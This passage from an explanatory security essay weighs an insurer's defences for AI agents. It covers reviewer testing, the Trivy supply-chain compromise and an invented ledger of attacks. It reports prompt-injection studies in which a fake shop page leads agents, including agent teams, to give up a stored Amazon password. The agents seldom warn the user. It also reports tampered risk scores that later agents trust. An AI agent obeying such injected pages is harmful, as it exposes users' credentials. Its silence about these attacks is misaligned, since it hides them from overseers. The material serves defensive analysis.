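The insurer could plant 40 test attacks in the review queue in the first month and 40 similar ones in the sixth. If reviewers caught 36 and then 28, their detection rate would have fallen from 90% to 70%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 37 percentage points, so the insurer could be fairly sure that detection had worsened, but not by how much. It would also need to keep the number of alerts similar in both months, or plan to analyse the effect of any change.

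People may also relax because failed attacks leave no sign. Malla and Siby tested a fake shop page that asked agents for a stored Amazon password. GPT-5.4 resisted in 57% of runs but explicitly warned the user in only about 1%. An operator who saw no warnings might conclude that nobody was attacking. The insurer should ask its vendor to log suspicious pages and messages even when the assistant handles them correctly.

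### When the tool holds too much

A security tool usually needs access to whatever it protects. The insurer's filter reads every claim, and an agent gateway may hold the password to the email system. An attacker who takes over the tool gets that access too.

In March 2026, attackers used Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known weaknesses, to distribute malicious code. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, says that the attackers had exploited a misconfiguration in late February and stolen an access token for its release system. The Trivy team disclosed that incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy automatically, so developers who requested an older, trusted version received malicious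 code.

Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634*, which reproduces the GitHub advisory, describes the code behind those labels as credential-stealing malware. It says the different components were exposed for about three to 12 hours. One exposure window began on 22 March, three days after the first malicious release, when an attacker again used compromised credentials to publish two more malicious versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the severity 9.4 out of 10.

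An alert from NHS Digital, which issues security warnings to English health organisations, advised organisations to treat any automated build process that had run an affected component as fully compromised. An organisation would then have to reset every password and key available to that process. A company that installed Trivy to reduce its risk could therefore have had to replace all of those credentials.

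The Trivy compromise is a single case, so it doesn't show how often attackers compromise security tools. Trivy is also a conventional scanner, not one built for machine learning. But the insurer's model scanner would have the same weakness if it updated itself automatically and ran on a machine with valuable passwords.

The insurer should run the scanner on the isolated machine it already uses for testing, and approve each release by its cryptographic hash. A version number isn't enough because version labels can be redirected, as they were in this case. Waiting two days before approving a new release would have avoided all the exposure windows in the advisory. But an update may contain protection against an attack that is already spreading, so urgent updates need a quicker review.

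For the filter, the main concern is stored data. If the vendor keeps every item for a year, it will hold 2.4 million of the insurer's documents and messages, compared with about 200,000 if it deletes them after 30 days. Both policies may protect equally well against prompt injection, but a thief who broke into the vendor would get about 12 times as much under the one-year policy.

A tool can also be dangerous because other software relies on its verdict. *HARP* (2026) studies multi-agent systems in which an attacker controls one of the agents. Tampering with a risk score was especially damaging, because later agents treated the score as evidence that a request was legitimate. Defences that checked only the incoming request or one agent's output weren't enough. If the insurer's filter marks a document as safe, the rule about email recipients should still apply to anything the assistant does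 with it.

Restricting a privilege to one trusted agent isn't enough to prevent its misuse. In the multi-agent version of the password test, only one agent could read stored passwords. Another agent saw the fake Amazon login and asked for the password, and the agent with access entered it without checking the web address. With GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 69% of runs against the team, compared with 11% against a single agent with access to everything. With the other three models, it succeeded in nearly every run under either arrangement.

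A different attack in the same study had the opposite result with GPT-5.2, succeeding in 75% of runs against the single agent and 47% against the team. Many of the team's failures to comply were accidental and occurred because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. The insurer shouldn't assume that dividing the assistant into several agents will make it safer or less safe.

### The insurer's ledger

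The insurer can keep a yearly record of every successful attack to see the overall effect of its filter. The numbers here are invented.

| Source of successful attacks | Year before the filter | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 12 | 2 |
| Other routes, from attackers who would have used them anyway | 3 | 3 |
| Other routes, from attackers redirected by the filter | 0 | 2 |
| Failures of the filter itself | 0 | 1 |
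| Total | 15 | 8 |

The vendor could truthfully say that successful attacks by email fell by 83%. Across the company, they fell by 47%.

The filter stopped ten successful attacks by email, and redirected attackers succeeded twice elsewhere, so the redirection rate is 20%. If *q* is that rate, the total after installation is:

2 + 3 + 1 + 10*q* = 6 + 10*q*

| Redirection rate | Total after | Change from 15 |
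|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | −60% |
| 20% | 8 | −47% |
| 50% | 11 | −27% |
| 90% | 15 | None |
| 100% | 16 | +7% |

The filter reduces the number of successful attacks unless at least nine in ten of the attacks it stops then succeed by another route. Displacement that severe would be unusual in the crime studies, but the insurer can't rule it out for its own attackers without checking.

Yearly totals will take a long time to settle the question. If the filter had no effect on email attacks, a split as uneven as 12 and 2 would occur by chance in only about one in 77 pairs of years. But a split as uneven as 15 and 8 would occur in about one in five. A rise from three to five on the other routes is no evidence of redirection. The insurer could be fairly confident that the filter had worked on email but still be unsure whether the whole company was safer.

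The ledger should also include costs, because one filter failure may do more harm than several stolen files. Suppose each ordinary attack costs $200,000, and the filter failure is a breach at the vendor that costs $2 million. The yearly loss would rise from $3 million to $3.4 million, even though the number of attacks, including the breach, would fall from 15 to eight. In this example, the filter saves money only if its failure costs less than $1.6 million, before counting the licence fee.

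Because real attacks are too rare to fill in the ledger reliably, the insurer should test each entry.

| Ledger entry | Test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Run the same adaptive test with the filter on and off | Testers may not attack as criminals do |
| Other routes | Pursue the same goals through the web portal, phone line and laptops, with the same budget | Measures how open each route is, not how many attackers use it |
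| Redirected attackers | After each blocked email, look for the same names, accounts or wording on other routes for 30 days | Misses attackers who change all of these |
| Filter failure through overload | Delay the filter's replies deliberately and count unchecked actions and held claims | Doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause the delay |
| Filter failure through compromise | Give testers the filter's own credentials in a copy of the system | Doesn't show how likely a compromise is |
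| Mistakes by staff, on any route | Plant test attacks with and without the filter's labels | Staff may behave differently if they suspect a test |

The tests also help with the redirection rate, which depends on how many blocked attackers try another route and how many of those succeed. If half of the blocked attackers try the web portal and 40% of those succeed, the rate is 20%. The insurer can't do much about how many try the portal, but it can strengthen the portal. If only 10% of the redirected attackers succeeded there, the redirection rate would fall to 5% and the yearly total to 6.5. A stronger portal might also stop some of the three attacks that would have come by other routes anyway.
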